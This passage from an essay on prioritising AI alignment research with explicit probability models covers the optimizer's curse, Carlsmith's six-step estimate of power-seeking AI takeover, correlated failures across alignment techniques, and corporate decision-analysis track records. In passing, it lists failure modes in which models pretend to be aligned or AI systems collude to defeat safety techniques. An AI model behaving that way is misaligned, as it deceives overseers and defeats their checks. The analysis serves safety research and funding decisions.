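This choice of distributions also matters in a recent argument about AI risk. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated an evaluator ranking 100 threats to humanity. The true probabilities followed a power law in which threats ten times as likely were one-tenth as numerous. About 68% of the estimates were within a factor of 100 of the true probability. In the median run, the evaluator overestimated the probability of the top-ranked threat by a factor of about 60,000.

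The rule for the best of ten or 76 explains nearly all of this. The largest of 100 errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation here is two orders of magnitude, so the expected error is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The result therefore mostly follows from the assumed size of the errors. One commenter objected that the true probabilities covered only about two orders of magnitude, while the errors covered about eight. In reply, titotal tried more varied threats and smaller errors, and the top estimate was still more than 100 times too high. The direction of the effect is convincing, but nobody has measured the distribution of the true probabilities or of the errors, so the size of the effect can't be used to correct a real estimate.

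A second simulation is closer to a research funder's problem. The danger estimates had errors of about one order of magnitude for half the threats and about two for the other half, but the two halves were otherwise alike. In the median run, the top threat from the poorly understood half looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat from the other half, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. A funder who uses raw estimates to rank a new theoretical agenda against a mature one could make the same mistake.

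### Are the probabilities too arbitrary to use?

The former GiveWell analyst objects to the whole approach. The analyst's essay describes "hazy probabilities", such as an atheist's 2% chance that a god exists. The atheist can't explain why the number is 2% and not 0.5%, and another atheist might say 0.001%. The analyst first put the chance that people will develop whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a working brain, within the analyst's lifetime at one in 10,000, then raised it to one in 100, and settled on one in 1,000 as a compromise. An earlier writer had called the Bayesian solution to the optimizer's curse "rather straightforward". Coverage Critic replies that this solution requires records of past estimates and measured results, which donors rarely have, and that assuming all outcomes are equally likely is no substitute.

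Many inputs to alignment models are hazy in this sense, including the Center for AI Safety's assumed relevance multipliers. Whether they are still useful depends on the decision. In the original example, B is the better choice if its chance of success is above 12.5%. If a knowledgeable person's guesses for B range from 1% to 5%, any particular figure is arbitrary, but every figure in that range favors A. If the guesses range from 5% to 20%, either option could be better, and picking 10% because it is in the middle hides that uncertainty.

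Hazy probabilities can also be tested once the outcomes are known. Besides calibration, Smith and von Winterfeldt describe resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to different cases. If one direction in ten succeeds, a forecaster who gives every direction a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them. A funder could test forecasters for both calibration and resolution with questions about usable results and adoption.

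### Keeping the whole range

The funder can replace a single number with an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 5% to 20%. The funder then prefers one direction only if it is worth more for every combination of values. If A's chance of success is between 40% and 60%, A is worth 0.04 to 0.06 points. If B's chance is between 5% and 9%, B is worth 0.02 to 0.036 points, so the funder prefers A. If B's chance is between 5% and 20%, B is worth 0.02 to 0.08 points, and the method doesn't rank either direction above the other.

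This is more honest than a single number when the evidence supports only a range. But the funder still has to spend the money, so they need another rule when the ranges give no verdict. Choosing the direction with the best worst case favours A, but that rule would also reject almost any research that people know little about. Choosing the direction with the best possible case favours B. The ends of the range are also guesses, and in this example the choice between guessing 9% and 20% determines whether there is a verdict.

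The traditional case for single probabilities comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices among gambles obey certain consistency rules acts as if they had one probability for each event and maximised expected utility. The rules are open to dispute. Smith and von Winterfeldt recount that the economist Maurice Allais devised an example in which Savage's own preferences broke them, and Savage decided to revise his preferences and keep the theory. Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more practical argument. He argued that because people have to act, "you still have to cash out all your uncertainty into a credence", meaning a degree of belief. Coverage Critic quotes this argument and rejects it.

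A funder can use ranges to check a decision without settling this dispute. In the earlier example of a well-studied and a speculative direction, the funder's prior was a guess, so the table shows how much directions would have to vary for the speculative one to rank higher under each of three guesses about the average direction.

| Value of the average direction (points) | Speculative direction wins if the standard deviation of true values is above |
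|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 |
| 0.02 | 0.037 |
| 0.04 | 0.020 |

If the funder is confident that the average is no more than 0.02 and the standard deviation no more than 0.03, the well-studied direction ranks first under every normal prior the funder considers plausible. If the average might be 0.04, the funder needs to think more carefully about the prior. This check covers only normal priors, so the funder should also try one that allows for exceptional research.

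Sometimes a comparison needs no numbers. Seth Baum's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, from GCRI, gives the example of nuclear power, which reduces the risk from climate change but may help nuclear weapons spread. Finding out whether it reduces total risk requires estimating both effects. But if saving energy would reduce climate risk just as well without helping nuclear weapons spread, it is the better option, and a detailed analysis would be wasted effort.

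### What unaided judgment assumes

A funder who distrusts all these numbers still has to choose between A and B. Choosing A to reduce risk as much as possible implicitly assumes that B's chance of success is below 12.5%. Ranking proposals by gut feeling doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse either, as Coverage Critic accepts, because the funder still tends to pick proposals that feel better than they are.

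In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter argued that charitable projects may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and that people's intuitions often don't reflect such differences. Amodei replied that successful people have a good feel for large and small effects but seldom multiply probabilities. Amodei also warned that once people start calculating, "all the caveats and uncertainties seem to disappear".

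Both dangers are smaller if the funder writes down a threshold instead of a precise estimate. For example, the funder could record that it chose A because B's chance of success seemed to be below one in eight, without having to decide whether that chance was 6% or 7%. The funder could also name the evidence that would change this view.

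## Correlated assumptions

The Monte Carlo model of direction A draws each input independently, but many inputs to a model of research are correlated. If findings about today's AI systems don't carry over to stronger ones, a research direction will probably produce fewer usable results, and those results will also do less to reduce the risk. The analyst has to specify how the inputs vary together, because widening the range of each one doesn't capture this correlation.

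### When two inputs rise together

Suppose a funder estimates a direction's benefit by multiplying the number of problems it will solve by the average risk reduction per problem. Both inputs are lognormal, with 90% intervals of 1 to 100 for the number of problems and 0.0001 to 0.01 percentage points for the reduction per problem. The top of each range is 100 times the bottom, so each input has a sigma of 1.4.

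Multiplying two quantities adds their logarithms. The variance of that sum is sigma1² + sigma2² + 2 × rho × sigma1 × sigma2, where rho is the correlation between the logarithms, from −1 to 1. In the earlier formula for a lognormal mean, e^(sigma²/2) times the median, the last term becomes an extra factor:

mean of product = mean1 × mean2 × e^(rho × sigma1 × sigma2)

If the inputs are independent, rho is zero and the expected benefit is about 0.07 points. A rho of 0.5 multiplies this by e^0.98, or about 2.7, which gives 0.19 points. If rho is −0.5, perhaps because the direction will solve many problems only if they are minor, the expected benefit is 0.027 points. The median benefit is 0.01 points in all three cases, so checking medians will not reveal a wrong assumption about rho. Dependence matters much less when the ranges are narrow. With tenfold ranges and a rho of 0.5, the factor is only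 1.3.

In the model of direction A, only the risk reduction has a very wide range, so even a perfect correlation between the risk reduction and the chance of a usable result would raise A's benefit only from 0.042 points to 0.053. But A's lead over B is so small that a correlation of about −0.2 would eliminate it. A negative correlation is plausible because the versions of a method that would reduce risk the most may also be the hardest to get working.

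Dependence between the two directions can matter even more than dependence within one. Learning the exact size of A's risk reduction was worth $4.7 million earlier, but that calculation held B's benefit fixed. If both payoffs instead depend on how dangerous advanced AI is, so that B's payoff is always four times A's, learning A's payoff would raise or lower the estimated value of both directions by the same factor. A would stay 6% ahead, so the information would be worth nothing. The funder would do better to study inputs that affect only one direction.

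### Carlsmith's six steps

Many people estimate the risk from AI by breaking it into a series of events. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) used this method to estimate the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% |
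| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't follow these steps, and by May 2022 had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

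Multiplying the six probabilities gives the correct result even if the steps are strongly correlated, provided that each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. Carlsmith warned that people may find it difficult to estimate them this way, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose steps 3 to 5 all depend on whether capable AI systems readily develop a tendency to seek power, and there is a 50% chance that they do. If they do, the three steps have probabilities of 60%, 85% and 60%. If they don't, the probabilities are 20%, 45% and 20%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures. But if step 3 happens, it is more likely that AI systems readily develop this tendency, so the probability of step 4 rises from 65% to 75%. If step 4 also happens, the probability of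 step 5 rises from 40% to 54%. The total risk is then 8.0% instead of 5.1%. Carlsmith's 65% and 40% may already include such an adjustment, but a reader can't tell from the numbers.

Carlsmith also gave a three-step version, which leaves out the step about incentives and lowers the probability of step 3 from 40% to 35%. Since Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives at 80%, the 35% must be a weighted average of 40% with strong incentives and about 15% without them. The 15% is rough because the figures are round, but Carlsmith clearly thought these steps were connected.

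The three-step version also gives about 5%. Carlsmith wrote it partly because a long list of steps can lower an estimate artificially. For instance, someone who never gives any step more than 90% can't put the risk from six steps above 53%. Carlsmith doubted that the shorter version removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

A hidden common cause also affects which research is worth funding. In the invented example, suppose one direction lowers the probability of step 3 by four percentage points, but only if AI systems readily seek power. It cuts the total risk by 0.50 points. A second direction lowers the probability of step 3 by the same amount, but only if AI systems do not readily seek power. It cuts the total risk by 0.09 points, because the later steps are much less likely in that case. A model that used the averages would value the two directions equally.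 The funder therefore needs to ask whether a method works in the situations where the other defences are also likely to fail.

### Drawing each step from a different person

Carlsmith's estimate uses a single number for each step. Alex Bates's 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* instead uses the varied answers of 42 people interested in AI risk, who were surveyed about a similar series of steps, assuming that advanced AI would eventually be built. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. The risk came out below 3% in just over half the simulations. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% was a geometric mean. The ordinary mean, which is the right one for calculating expected benefit, was about 9.6%.

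The program chose a new person for every step, so it treated people's opinions about different steps as independent. One reader objected with an example in which one person gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each step 99%. Multiplying each person's six answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Choosing one of the two people at random for each step gives an average of only 2.6%, because most simulations mix the two views. The reader argued that such people probably disagree about how the world works, and that if one was wrong about the first step, we should trust that person less about the rest.

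Another reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own answers together and comparing the results. Bates found that this raised the mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%. Missing answers may explain some of the difference, but correlations between answers probably explain much of it. Bates called the objection the strongest to the essay, but thought the main conclusion survived. The correlations between most pairs of steps were modest, and merging some steps left a similar pattern, with many low-risk simulations and a few with very high risk.

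Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why they are correlated. If some people give high numbers to everything because they are pessimistic, mixing answers from different people removes part of that bias. If they have noticed a real common cause, such as AI systems being hard to control at every stage, mixing discards that information. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

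### The Analytica model

The most elaborate version of Carlsmith's argument is an interactive model with roughly 150 components, built in Analytica and described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. They can also give weight to more general arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology.

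The model can turn each probability into a distribution that matches the spread of the reviewers' answers. Starting from Carlsmith's figures and widening the distributions lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The article explains why with a formula that holds for any two uncertain quantities:

mean of (x × y) = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

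The covariance is positive if x and y tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. With zero covariance, uncertainty about each step does not change the mean risk, so the falling median is no reason to think the world is safer. If one rewrites the argument as six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same uncertainty raises the median risk.

This explanation corrects a common misreading of Bates's result, but it assumes the covariance is zero. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that the real covariances are probably not zero and that the model leaves them out. In the example with power-seeking systems, the steps have a positive covariance, and uncertainty about those steps raised the mean from 5.1% to 8.0%.

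Leaving out the covariance also misrepresents what experts believe. According to the article, the model gives a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%. But the reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%. Much of this gap probably arises because the model treats the steps as independent when it multiplies them, which separates answers that came from the same reviewer.

A workshop on the model showed how hard it is to supply the right conditional probabilities. To estimate the probability of step 4, participants had to imagine several different situations in which the first three steps had happened. In some, well-behaved AI systems were already helping with defence. In others, earlier accidents had put everyone on guard, or a dangerous system had appeared too suddenly for anyone to respond. Participants then had to average their estimates across these situations, weighting each by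 its likelihood. They also suggested splitting step 3 into separate questions about whether anyone would build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones.

### Two directions with the same weak point

Funders usually support several directions and hope that at least one of them works. Suppose two directions each have a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, both fail 25% of the time. Now suppose both depend on whether findings from today's models carry over to stronger ones, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each direction succeeds 90% of the time, and if it is false, 10%. Each direction still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that both fail is:

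0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 41%

Adding more directions that share this assumption helps little. Ten of them would all fail 17% of the time, compared with 0.1% for ten independent directions.

A weaker direction can therefore be a better addition. Suppose a third direction has only a 40% chance of success but doesn't depend on whether findings carry over. Pairing it with one of the first two leaves a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance that both fail, compared with 41% for the first two together. It would be the better second choice with any chance of success above 18%.

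This argument assumes that one success is enough. Suppose one success cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If a second success adds nothing, the expected reduction is 0.075 points for two independent directions and 0.059 for the two that share an assumption. If the two reductions add up, the expected reduction is 0.1 points for either pair, and a funder who cares only about that figure has no reason to avoid the shared assumption. If the methods are useful only in combination, for example because one detects a problem and the other corrects it, the shared assumption is an advantage, because both succeed 41% of the time instead of 25%. The funder has to decide which case applies before paying extra for independent directions.

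### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several safety techniques so that one can work when another fails. Safety engineers often picture the techniques as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes line up. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a version for AI whose layers include giving systems harmless goals and reliably detecting and disabling dangerous systems. How well the layers protect together depends on how reliable each one is and whether they fail independently.

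*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much independence matters. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Partial correlation can also greatly increase the risk. A single condition that defeats all ten techniques and has a 1% chance of arising makes joint failure 100 million times more likely than if failures were independent.

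Dung and Mai looked for such conditions by comparing seven alignment techniques. Three fit easily into current training methods: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor. The other four are debate between AI systems, representation engineering, Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Representation engineering, a kind of interpretability, finds and alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to solve, and a new system then learns from the combined answers.

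They considered seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique may fail to provide safety:

- **Cost:** Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to defeat the technique.
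- **Spillover:** Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Evaluation:** Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** Models extend what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

A cross in the table means the technique is vulnerable to that condition, a dash means it isn't, and a question mark means Dung and Mai were unsure.

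| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| AI ratings | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
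| Iterated amplification | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

The three techniques that are cheapest to adopt fail in nearly the same conditions. AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and human ratings differ only on collusion. A developer who uses all three therefore gets much less protection than three techniques that failed independently would give. Scientist AI shares the fewest failure modes with the others. It shares only cost with iterated amplification, and no definite failure mode with the other five.

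Representation engineering is the most distinctive of the techniques that fit current training. It shares two failure modes with each of the others and only one, generalisation, with debate. Dung and Mai recommend more research on whether debate can work within current training methods, because debate and representation engineering together might guard against almost all the other failure modes. They also argue that funders should often choose a less correlated technique over one with fewer failure modes, as in the example of the direction with a 40% chance.

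The cost column needs separate treatment because a cheap technique can't make up for an expensive one that a developer refuses to use. Scientist AI is therefore a useful addition only if somebody will pay for it, and Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might. Some techniques may also be hard to combine. Scientist AI needs a new architecture, while debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. An alternative technique can still be valuable in reserve if developers could switch to it when the current methods show signs of failing.

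All these entries are theoretical judgments by two researchers, who call their analysis highly exploratory. Their written discussion is also more negative than their table in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and they count capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI. If the table included these judgments, iterated amplification would share three failure modes with AI ratings instead of one, and Scientist AI would share one with each of the cheap techniques.

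Counting shared failure modes also ignores how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 40% chance that models generalise dangerously, and that debate and representation engineering would each fail 90% of the time in that case. Both would fail at least 32% of the time, despite sharing only one failure mode. Two other techniques might share six failure conditions, each with a 2% chance of arising, but these could defeat both techniques at most 12% of the time. To use the table, a funder needs the probability of each column's condition and an estimate of how often each technique fails under it.

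Dung and Mai also left out AI control, monitoring and safety evaluations, though they thought these were promising because they work so differently. The table can therefore support some interpretability research as a complement to current training, but it doesn't show whether interpretability or control would be the better complement.

### Measuring and modelling the connections

Researchers could measure some of this overlap. For example, they could plant hidden flaws in 100 models and try two detection methods. If each method misses 20 models and the methods fail independently, about four models should get past both. If 15 do, the second method adds little. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit described earlier, an interpretability method revealed misaligned behaviour that ordinary tests had missed, which hints that the overlap may be only partial. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural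 ones, though, and tests on today's models can't show which methods will fail together on much stronger ones.

When nobody can measure the correlation, a funder can test the extremes. Two directions with a 50% chance each could both fail anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time, depending on the correlation, so the chance of at least one success is between 50% and 100%. Replacing the second with the independent 40% direction gives 70%, which falls between those extremes. The funder then only has to judge whether the correlation between the two stronger directions is above 0.2, because above that level the 40% direction is the better addition. In the example where both depend on findings carrying over, the correlation is 0.64. A funder who is confident that two directions share an important assumption therefore doesn't need a precise figure.

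The most informative remedy is to include the common cause in the model, as reactor analysts do for failures that could disable several safety systems at once. Each run of a Monte Carlo simulation first randomly determines whether today's findings carry over, then uses each direction's chance of success given that outcome.

A Bayesian network does the same for many connected events. It is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events that depend on it, and it gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The two-direction example needs five numbers: the chance that findings carry over, and each direction's chance of success if they do and if they don't. The network can then be used to calculate how one result changes the probability of another. If the first direction fails, the chance that findings carry over drops from 50% to 10%, and the second direction's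 chance of success drops from 50% to 18%. A funder who can wait for the first result should then switch to the independent direction, which still has a 40% chance of success.

Large networks are hard to fill in because the number of probabilities grows quickly with the number of causes. An event with six yes-or-no causes needs 64 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and experts may never have thought about most of these combinations.

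### Mapping the whole argument

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to draw such a network for the entire debate about catastrophic risk from AI. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), expands Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements. The network covers possible paths to human-level AI, how suddenly AI might improve, whether trained systems could develop goals of their own, and how humanity might lose control. It also covers how different kinds of safety research might affect these outcomes, which would matter most to a funder choosing among research directions.

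The team planned to fill the map with experts' probabilities and run Monte Carlo simulations on it, so that users could see, for example, how the payoff of a research strategy would change if computer hardware improved faster. When the team began publishing the map in 2021, this numerical part was still mostly a plan. The 2022 report describes software that could accept probability estimates, but the map the project produced had few numbers. The Analytica model of Carlsmith's steps, from the same project, put numbers only on those steps and a few general arguments, not on the links between research directions and outcomes.

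Some later quantitative work is narrower in scope. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, for instance, presents nine probabilistic models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Analysts can at least compare parts of such models with real attacks, which isn't possible for most of the wider map.

Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes a system meant to reduce the labour of building a model. A language model extracts the structure of a written argument and then adds probabilities, and the software turns the result into a Bayesian network. Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's argument and reported that it reduced weeks of work to minutes, although the extraction was imperfect and the validation preliminary. The *Discussion* chapter recommends handling correlations by adding hidden common causes and by recalculating the results under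 different assumptions. For example, the culture of AI research might influence both how fast AI advances and how much developers spend on safety. Another option is a copula, a function that links inputs without changing the distribution of each one.

Better language models should make fewer extraction errors, but they can't extract probabilities that nobody wrote down. Carlsmith's main argument gives the probability of each step only for the case where all the earlier steps have happened. A full network also needs the probability of step 3 if strong incentives are absent. The 15% calculated above comes from comparing two versions of the argument, and most written arguments have only one. A language model could fill the gaps with its own estimates, but a funder would then need to know which numbers came from the model.

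## The record of decision analysis in companies and public research

Alignment funders have barely begun to use explicit models, but companies and government agencies have used them for decades to choose products, drugs and research projects. The method, called decision analysis, dates from the 1960s. An analyst lists the options, estimates the probability and value of each possible outcome, and calculates which option has the highest expected value. *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990−2001* (Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner, 2002) describes 86 published applications.

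This sample is biased toward successes. A company whose analysis led to an expensive mistake has little reason to publish it, and people who write about an analysis have often worked on it. For example, the list includes Keefer's own bidding system for Gulf Oil.

### A billion dollars at Kodak

*The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999* (Clemen and Kwit, 2001) uses the company's records to estimate that decision analysis contributed about $1 billion over the decade. The paper points out that organisations find the value of decision analysis hard to document because most of the decisions are one-offs.

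The gain from analysing a one-off decision is the value of the chosen option minus the value of what the company would otherwise have done. Accounts can eventually show what the chosen option earned, but never what the alternative would have earned. When Clemen and Kwit published, most of the earnings from a strategy chosen in 1998 and from its alternative were still forecasts, so the $1 billion must be largely a difference between estimates.

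The estimated gain over a company's existing plan tends to be too large because the company picks the option with the highest estimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. For example, a company might consider three strategies, including its existing plan, that would all earn the same amount. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of $20 million, the highest estimate will on average exceed the estimate for the existing plan by 0.85 standard deviations, or about $17 million. After 60 such decisions, the company's records would show a total gain of about $1 billion, although it had gained nothing.

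Real strategies differ in value, so part of the recorded gain is usually genuine. If the true values in the example also had a standard deviation of $20 million, the average recorded gain would be $24 million per decision, and the actual gain would be half of that. Correcting Kodak's figure this way would require knowing how large its analysts' errors were and how much its options differed in value.

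Clemen and Kwit also credit decision analysis with helping people think more carefully about alternatives and understand risk better. These benefits could matter more than the arithmetic, but they are even harder to measure.

### Kodak's later decline

Kodak went bankrupt in 2012, after digital photography had replaced film. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, studied internal documents and interviewed 27 people who had helped make the company's decisions. They found that Kodak had nevertheless forecast as early as 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. The company invested heavily in digital research, sold dozens of digital products, and had the largest share of the digital camera market in the mid-2000s.

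Kodak's managers knew roughly what was coming but not which products or business models would make money from it. Digital cameras went on sale in the mid-1980s, but consumers did not buy them in large numbers until the late 1990s. In the meantime, the film business kept growing and stayed very profitable, which made it hard to persist with unprofitable digital projects. Kodak repeatedly changed chief executives and strategies.

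The $1 billion could be real despite Kodak's bankruptcy. The company could have chosen well among many separate projects and still lost the business that paid for them, and it might have done worse without the analysis. But the total doesn't show that Kodak had chosen the right overall direction. A laboratory could likewise choose well among interpretability projects while putting too much of its money into interpretability.

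Vinokurova and Kapoor also found that through the late 1990s, Kodak's leaders judged digital projects partly by whether they could match the profits from film. This is the wrong baseline if film is going to disappear anyway. Suppose film earns $300 million a year and a digital business would earn $100 million. The digital business looks poor, but once customers have stopped buying film, the company would earn nothing without it.

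Alignment funders could make the same mistake by judging a new monitoring method expensive compared with reading a model's written reasoning today. They should compare it with what written reasoning will reveal in a few years, which may be much less.

### DuPont and SmithKline Beecham

The chemical company DuPont built decision analysis into several of its regular business processes. According to *Management and Application of Decision and Risk Analysis in Du Pont*, DuPont teams came up with alternative strategies, chose those with the greatest expected value to shareholders, and planned how to carry them out. One business used this approach to develop a strategy said to add $175 million in value.

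The figure concerns one business in a large company and was presumably chosen because it was impressive. To judge the method, we would also need the results of the other analyses, including any that recommended a worse strategy. Manifund's account of its grant to Timaeus has the same weakness.

SmithKline Beecham, a drug company, had a problem more like a research funder's. *How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998) explains that the information needed to choose among drug projects came largely from the projects' champions, who were competing for money. In most companies, a project's advocates also put forward only one plan. In 1993 SmithKline Beecham began experimenting with ways to take the politics out of these decisions.

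R&D Today's summary of the article describes the new process. Analysts valued each project with a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every choice and every uncertain event. They gave each project a high and a low valuation instead of a single number. A selection panel debated these valuations until everyone was content with them. An independent group inside the company then put together a portfolio, so the panel could review the overall mix of projects without reopening the valuations.

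People in the company accepted the process as fair, and the new portfolio's projected return on assets was three times higher. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (Menke, 2013) cites a gain of $2.6 billion from an effort that cost several million dollars. It also describes an oil company that spent about $1 million on a similar effort and reported a gain of about $1 billion.

Menke, a consultant in this field, stresses that both gains are in expected value. Research only creates an asset, and whether it earns anything depends on the people who later manufacture, market and sell it. Menke thinks it is almost impossible to tell how much of a company's eventual earnings came from choosing its research projects well.

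The projected gains are so much larger than the cost that the work would have paid for itself even if the projections were mostly wrong. If SmithKline Beecham's process cost $5 million, only 0.2% of the projected $2.6 billion had to be real to cover it. This is a better argument for the process than the $2.6 billion figure itself, but it assumes that the new portfolio was at least slightly better than the old one, which nobody could check by running both.

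An alignment funder could easily copy the order of the steps. The people who know most about a research direction usually work on it, and they have an interest in its funding. If a panel settles the estimates before anyone calculates the ranking, its members will find it harder to adjust a number to rescue a favourite project. But the panel's agreement wouldn't make the estimates accurate, as the experiments on judging research ideas showed.

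Menke tried to get closer to realised value by comparing share prices. Shares in drug companies with good portfolio management outperformed both the S&P 500 and a Dow Jones index of drug companies, which Menke calls a strong association. But successful drug companies can afford sophisticated planning departments, and a consultant looking for good practice is likely to look at successful companies. One very profitable drug could also raise a company's share price regardless of how the company chose its other projects.

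### Forecasts compared with results

A more direct test is to compare a company's forecasts for its projects with what those projects later earned. Few companies publish this comparison. *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (Cooper and Sommer, 2023) reports one exception, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G).

P&G has used Monte Carlo simulation to value new products. Cooper and Edgett explain in *Portfolio Management*, a guide to choosing new products, that the company made high, low and likely estimates for every variable, including revenue, costs and launch date. The simulation gave a range for each product's net present value, which is its future earnings minus its future costs, with later amounts counting for less.

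According to Cooper and Sommer, P&G's forecast NPV was on average less than half the actual NPV. The optimizer's curse by itself would produce the opposite. The gap may be because a few products did extremely well. Suppose P&G forecast $10 million for each of ten products, and nine earned $8 million while one earned $150 million. The average result would be about $22 million, more than twice the average forecast, even though nine of the ten forecasts were too high. P&G could also measure results only for products it launched, so the comparison would leave out any it cancelled after disappointing tests.

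Cooper and Sommer ask how useful net present value (NPV) can be for deciding which projects to approve if it can be wrong by a factor of two. The answer depends on whether the error is the same for every project. Forecasts that were all exactly half the true value would still rank the projects correctly, but the ranking could be badly wrong if some forecasts were twice the true value and others a quarter of it. An average error can't distinguish these cases, so a funder who wants to learn from past forecasts should record the forecast and the result for each project.

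Cooper and Sommer also report that about 25% of the new products that companies decide to develop succeed, compared with about 60% of those approved for launch. A 25% success rate may be excellent if the successes are valuable enough, since a successful product can return many times its cost. A research funder who backs long shots hopes for the same pattern.

They mainly recommend continuing to update the forecasts. A company builds a rough version of the product, shows it to customers, revises it and tries again. Armstrong, an American manufacturer, developed a seamless acoustic ceiling through six such rounds, each lasting several months, and had better estimates of sales and costs after each one. In one European study, the median time between demonstrations to customers was 17 to 24 weeks for physical products.

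An alignment team can test its method on current AI models at similar intervals to find out whether it works and whether developers want it. But the difference between today's models and the ones the method is meant for may be much larger than the difference between a prototype ceiling and the final product.

Each review should compare a project's future value with its future cost, because money already spent can't be recovered. If a $10 million alignment project has spent $8 million, and disappointing results have lowered its expected risk reduction to 0.015 percentage points, finishing it would reduce risk by 0.0075 points per million dollars of the remaining $2 million. Direction A in the earlier example reduces risk by 0.005 points per million, so the funder should finish the project, even though 0.015 points is a poor return on the full $10 million. If the same results had come after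 only $2 million, with $8 million left to spend, finishing would reduce risk by less than 0.002 points per million, and the funder should stop.

Cooper and Sommer cite a survey in which between 71% and 85% of businesses judged a project's success by measures such as whether it was on schedule and within budget. These measures don't show whether research is still useful, since a grant-funded project can meet every deadline even after its results no longer matter.

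### Do companies that rely on financial models choose better?

The strongest evidence against explicit models comes from surveys of companies. *New product portfolio management* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 1999) compared 205 American companies on how they chose their new products and how good the resulting portfolios were. Cooper and Edgett report how common each method was.

| Method | Businesses using it | Businesses using it as the main method |
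|---|---|---|
| Financial measures, such as NPV or payback time | 77.3% | 40.4% |
| Strategic (divide the budget among types of project, then rank within each) | 64.8% | 26.6% |
| Charts of risk against reward | 40.6% | 8.3% |
| Scoring on several criteria | 37.9% | 18.3% |
| Checklists | 17.5% | 2.7% |

*Portfolio management for new product development* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 2001) concluded that financial methods, though the most rigorous, "yield the worst results overall". Businesses that relied mainly on these methods had the worst portfolios on six measures of performance. Their projects were of lower value, poorly balanced and badly matched to the company's strategy. Scoring models seemed best at picking valuable projects.

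The businesses with the best portfolios had clear, formal procedures, applied them to every project, and combined 2.4 methods on average. A fair reading is that a systematic process was associated with good results and depending mainly on financial calculations with bad ones, which is not evidence for gut feeling.

The companies chose their own methods, though, so the methods may not have caused the difference. For example, a company in a shrinking market may put its finance department in charge because it is short of money, and its new products may do badly because the market is shrinking.

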